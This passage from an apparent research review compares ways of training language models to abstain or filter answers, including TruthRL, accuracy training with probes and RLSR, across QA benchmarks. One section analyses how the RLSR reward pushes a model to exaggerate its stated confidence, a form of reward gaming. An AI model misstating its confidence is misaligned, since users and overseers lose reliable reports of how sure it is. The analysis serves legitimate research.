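On TriviaQA, for example, Qwen2.5-7B starts with an error rate of 40%. At 73% coverage, semantic entropy reduces that to 22% and TruthRL to 16%, although their distinguishing abilities are almost equal (86.8% and 86.2%). Small differences in distinguishing ability can still matter, as with Qwen3-8B on PopQA. TruthRL answers only 20% of those questions, so a deficit of one point adds four points of risk. The filtered starting model has a lower risk there, 28.5% against 31.5%.

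Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite a similar result for classifiers that learn when to reject an input. In a 2023 study, Feng and colleagues found that the benefit of learned rejection can come from a better classifier instead of a better rejection rule.

### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

If TruthRL's advantage comes from its answers, ordinary accuracy training should provide it too. In TAPS (train for accuracy, then post-hoc select), Zhang, Wang and colleagues train the model for accuracy alone with GRPO and then filter its answers. They started each method from the same model and used the same training questions, training separately for each dataset. Natural Questions and TriviaQA supplied 10,000 training questions each, and PopQA supplied 5,000.

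Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared TAPS with TruthRL at three abstention rewards and with two other methods, *R-Tuning* (2023) and *UCPO* (2026). *R-Tuning* has a main version, which teaches the model to answer and then state whether it is sure, and another version that teaches it to refuse. They used the main version and counted "I am unsure" as an abstention, whereas Wei and colleagues tested a different version. *UCPO* has three outcomes, like TruthRL, but calculates the advantage of an abstention separately from those of right and wrong answers. This is meant to avoid penalising honest abstentions when a group has many right answers.

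The table shows average risk over the nine combinations. Each row uses the coverage of the method named in it.

| Abstention training | Its own risk | Starting model, entropy | Starting model, probe | Accuracy-trained, entropy | Accuracy-trained, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 31.2% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
| TruthRL, reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
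| TruthRL, reward +0.5 | 28.1% | 31.4% | 31.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

When a probe filters its answers, the accuracy-trained model has an average risk 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning, 9.4 points lower than UCPO and 1.5 points lower than TruthRL. R-Tuning and UCPO also do worse on average than the starting model with a filter, so they are poor evidence that a model needs to learn to abstain.

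UCPO's average includes some very bad results on PopQA. After UCPO training, Qwen3-8B answered 41% of the questions and got 72% of those answers wrong. Withholding the starting model's answers at random would have left about 78% of the remaining answers wrong. One possible reason is that UCPO discards groups of sampled responses that do not contain both a right and a wrong answer. PopQA has many questions that the model never answers correctly, so training cannot use them to teach it to abstain.

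The advantage over TruthRL depends on the model:

| Model | Comparisons in which accuracy training with a probe had lower risk | Average difference in risk from TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9 of 9 | −5.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 of 9 | +0.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 9 | −0.1 points |

TruthRL's risk is 0.3 points lower on average across the two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 and Llama. Llama's near tie also depends on a single PopQA comparison, in which TruthRL's risk was 6.8 points higher. The overall lead therefore comes from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model of the three. Zhang, Wang and colleagues consider this promising because reasoning models are becoming more common, but one model is not enough to establish that reasoning is the cause.

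The 17 wins out of 27 are also weaker evidence than they look. The three versions of TruthRL have similar coverage and are compared with the same accuracy-trained model, so the 27 comparisons are effectively nine, each repeated with small changes. At TruthRL's default reward of 0, the probe wins six of nine, two of them by about 0.1 points or less.

### How much of TruthRL's lost accuracy is abstention

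The matched comparison helps explain the large drops in overall accuracy that TruthRL causes. At the default reward, TruthRL's overall accuracy averages 42% over the nine combinations, compared with 45% for the starting models when they answer everything. Accuracy training raised the starting models' accuracy by between 2.4 and 5.9 points in each case, so its average is between 47% and 51%. Without matching coverage, TruthRL therefore appears to lose 5 to 9 points compared with accuracy training.

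When the probe withholds enough of the accuracy-trained models' answers to match TruthRL's coverage, those models average only 0.2 more right answers per 100 questions than TruthRL (calculated from the published coverages and risks). Almost all of TruthRL's apparent loss therefore comes from answering fewer questions. The results show little sign that abstention training made it worse than accuracy training on the questions it answers.

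A filter can lower TruthRL's coverage but not raise it, because the model gives no answer to the questions it declines. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested such a filter with Qwen3-8B by fitting a probe to the questions that TruthRL answered. On TriviaQA, TruthRL with the probe had almost the same risk-coverage curve as the accuracy-trained model with a probe. On Natural Questions and PopQA, TruthRL was competitive and sometimes better at low coverage, while the accuracy-trained model was better near the top of TruthRL's coverage range. Combining abstention training with a filter might therefore benefit someone who needs only a few very reliable answers.

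### Accuracy training can spoil the filter

Accuracy training lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons of the model before and after training, with the same kind of filter applied to both. The average reduction was 3.55 points. But sometimes the answers improved while the filter's ranking of them got worse.

For the two Qwen models, AUROC mostly changed little. For Llama, all three scores that need no labelled data often became much less useful, especially on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The probe remained more useful because the researchers refitted it after training. Across all models, datasets and sources of confidence, AURC improved in 28 of 36 cases, including many where AUROC fell. Better answers can therefore outweigh a worse ranking, though not always.

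The clearest failure is Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, filtered by semantic entropy:

| Coverage | Risk: starting model | Risk: accuracy-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 19.8% | 36.9% |
| 33% | 34.5% | 40.6% |
| 47% | 43.8% | 42.2% |
| 51% | 46.3% | 43.3% |

After accuracy training, withholding more answers barely reduces the risk. Ties may be the reason. Accuracy-only training makes a model's answers less varied, so many questions may tie at an entropy of zero, and the filter then has to choose among them at random. The probe gives a continuous score and avoids this problem. At 15% coverage, its risk fell from 28.2% before accuracy training to 23.8% afterwards. (The researchers do not test this explanation.)

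A user without labelled data therefore cannot assume that accuracy training followed by a filter will work well at low coverage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that training which preserves calibration might help, since it would give the filter a better signal.

### How far the comparison reaches

All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and every test consists of short factual questions. Larger models, questions with retrieved documents and tasks with many steps remain untested. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained and tested on questions from the same dataset, which favours the probe. In that setting, the probe's labels can come from the reference answers that accuracy training already needs, but a new kind of question could require new labels.

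Grading errors are larger than some of the differences between methods. The language model that graded the test answers agreed with people on 91% of 300 outputs. It almost never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected 8 or 9 right answers per 100 outputs. This rate was about the same for the starting models, the accuracy-trained models and TruthRL, so the check shows no sign of bias towards one method. But with only 100 outputs from each, it could miss a difference of a few points, and TruthRL is only 1.5 points behind.

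A separate experiment found that a learned filter can transfer badly. Terven and colleagues, whose threshold-based rewards had little effect, also trained a selector for Qwen3-14B to judge whether an answer is right from the question and the answer. The selector is a second set of small adjustments to the same model, trained on 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. They did not train the model that gave the answers.

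On TriviaQA, the selector had 30.9% coverage and 14.5% risk, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for a calibrated version of P(True). Reinforcement learning with matching rewards had 28% coverage and 22% risk, but the selector had more training questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method. On Natural Questions, the selector did better than the P(True) filter but still scored worse than abstaining on every question, because it had been trained and calibrated on TriviaQA and its probabilities did not fit the new questions.

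Evidence from models without special abstention training also favours making the abstention decision outside the model. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), an external threshold of 75% scored higher than the model's own choice to abstain in seven of eight open models, although these are point estimates.

Confident errors limit how much any filter can improve accuracy. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at questions that two instruction-tuned models answered with at least 95% confidence. Agreement between repeated answers was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.52. Withholding a fifth of the answers raised accuracy by only 3.1 to 5.5 points. The Qwen model's accuracy rose from 73.8% to 79.3%, while a perfect filter would have raised it to 92%. The test is hard by design, because selecting only high-confidence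 answers removes most of the variation in confidence that a filter could use.

### Training directly on the risk-coverage curve

Another approach keeps the confidence estimate inside the model but trains it to rank answers rather than to be calibrated. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes RLSR (reinforcement learning for selection reward), which uses a reward based on AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve.

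AURC weights an error by its confidence rank. With *n* answers, the one ranked *k*th from the bottom has the weight

α = 1/*n* + 1/(*n* − 1) + … + 1/(*n* − *k* + 1)

For five answers, the weights α from least to most confident are 0.20, 0.45, 0.78, 1.28 and 2.28. A reward that followed AURC exactly would give −α for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. RLSR gives −α for a wrong answer and +α for a right one, so the model also gains by being confident when it is right.

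An answer's rank depends on all the other answers, which makes it awkward to use in training, so RLSR ranks answers within each training batch. In the main experiments, a batch had 48 questions with 32 sampled answers each, so 1,536 answers were ranked together. The top answer has a weight of about 7.9 and one in the middle about 0.7. GRPO then compares the rewards of the 32 answers to each question as usual, except that it doesn't divide by their standard deviation.

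Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on either the modified HotpotQA questions or the mathematics problems that Damani and colleagues used. They compared RLSR with accuracy-only training and RLCR. All three methods used the same settings and had the model write an analysis and a confidence during training, so only the reward differed.

| Trained on | Tested on | AURC: accuracy-only | RLCR | RLSR | Accuracy at 25% coverage: accuracy-only | RLCR | RLSR |
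|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Two HotpotQA sets | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 42.0% | 49.0% | 63.2% |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 52.9% | 54.3% | 60.7% |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics sets | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 70.7% | 75.5% | 78.4% |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 43.9% | 53.8% | 56.3% |

RLSR has the best AURC in every row. The improvement is largest on questions like those in training. On the modified HotpotQA set, AURC fell from 0.55 with RLCR to 0.44 with RLSR, but on ordinary HotpotQA it fell only from 0.46 to 0.44. After mathematics training, RLSR was better than RLCR on problems from its training source but worse on MATH-500 (0.36 against 0.33).

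Luo and colleagues say that RLSR's error rate at full coverage is usually similar to or slightly higher than the other methods'. Its advantage appears as coverage falls. RLSR may therefore lose a little accuracy while making the remaining answers much easier to filter.

All three models seem weak compared with earlier work. On the ordinary HotpotQA test, RLSR correctly answered 59% of the half of the questions it was most confident about. Damani and colleagues' RLCR model, trained from the same base model on the same questions, correctly answered 62% of all the questions. Luo and colleagues updated far fewer parameters, which may be one reason. Their comparison of the rewards is fair, but it does not show that RLSR would beat a well-trained RLCR model.

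Two further checks make the results on unfamiliar tasks less certain. With 32 questions per batch instead of 48, RLSR's AURC on the six other datasets rose from 0.41 to 0.47, no better than accuracy-only training. The researchers did not try smaller batches with the other rewards. On the four datasets that a language model graded, RLSR's lead over RLCR shrank from 0.04 to 0.01 when gpt-oss-20b replaced the original grader.

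Luo and colleagues also tested the models trained on HotpotQA on medical exam questions, aiming for 75% accuracy. They chose a threshold for each model on one half of the data and applied it to the other. RLSR answered 3.0% of the questions (38) and got 78.9% of those right, while RLCR answered 1.4% (18) and got 72.2% right. The accuracy-only model could not reach the target at any threshold. With so few answers, the difference in accuracy between RLSR and RLCR could easily be chance, and such low coverage would be of little use in most applications.

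### Why RLSR does not make confidence honest

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that RLSR trains the order of the confidences, not their values. On the HotpotQA tests, RLSR's ECE was 0.24, compared with 0.05 for RLCR.

The reward in fact gives the model a reason to exaggerate. An answer with probability *p* of being right and weight α earns on average

*p*α − (1 − *p*)α = (2*p* − 1)α

If *p* is above 50%, a higher rank always pays more. The model does best by stating the highest confidence it can, whether its chance of being right is 55% or 95%. If *p* is below 50%, it does best by stating the lowest. RLSR therefore fails Tan and colleagues' condition for honest confidence. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

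If the model followed this incentive fully, it would use only two levels of confidence, which would even harm the ranking. Moving one answer up the list pushes others down, but the reward for a single answer doesn't include that effect. The trained model was far from this extreme. On the medical questions, it stated 100% confidence for only 3% of its answers.

RLSR always rewards a right answer more than a wrong one at the same rank, so it does not encourage deliberate errors. But a model that maximizes this reward gains almost nothing by raising its chance of answering a hard question correctly from 10% to 40%, because it would rank that answer lowest either way. This could partly explain the slightly higher error rate at full coverage.

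Someone who needs the probabilities themselves, and not just a filter, would have to rescale them or use RLCR.

### RLSR against accuracy training with a strong filter

Because an accuracy-only model's stated confidence is a weak filter, Luo and colleagues also tried self-consistency, which measures how many of eight responses agree with the answer the model gives. They retrained RLCR and RLSR with agreement as the confidence in the reward, and applied it to the existing accuracy-only model without retraining. These are the results after HotpotQA training:

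| Training | Confidence | AURC, HotpotQA | AURC, other datasets | Accuracy at 25% coverage, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLSR | Stated | 0.44 | 0.41 | 63.2% |
| Accuracy-only | Agreement | 0.37 | 0.38 | 73.4% |
| RLCR | Agreement | 0.42 | 0.45 | 68.4% |
| RLSR | Agreement | 0.35 | 0.37 | 73.4% |

An ordinary accuracy-trained model with a strong filter therefore beats RLSR's stated confidence, on HotpotQA and elsewhere. When both models use agreement as the confidence, RLSR leads by only 0.02 on HotpotQA and 0.01 elsewhere. AURC in the main test had a standard deviation of about 0.01 across five random seeds for generating answers, which does not include variation between training runs. Most of RLSR's advantage in the main results comes from the poor confidence estimates of the models it was compared with.

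RLSR's stated confidence still takes much less compute to use, since it needs one response instead of eight. It makes sense for someone who can do special training but not repeated sampling.

Mao, Durand and colleagues (2026), in *SelectLLM*, also build selective prediction into training, specifically fine-tuning. Their method optimises performance on the questions the model answers, aiming to balance coverage against usefulness. They tested it on TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and MedConceptsQA, a set of questions about medical concepts. The abstract reports significantly better abstention than "standard baselines" while accuracy stays high, but gives no coverage or accuracy figures. It therefore does not show whether SelectLLM would beat accuracy training followed by a filter.

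Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared TruthRL, R-Tuning and UCPO with accuracy training plus a separate filter. Luo and colleagues did the same for RLSR, using self-consistency as the filter. Neither team compared RLSR with an accuracy-trained model filtered by a probe, which, like RLSR, would need only one response per question.
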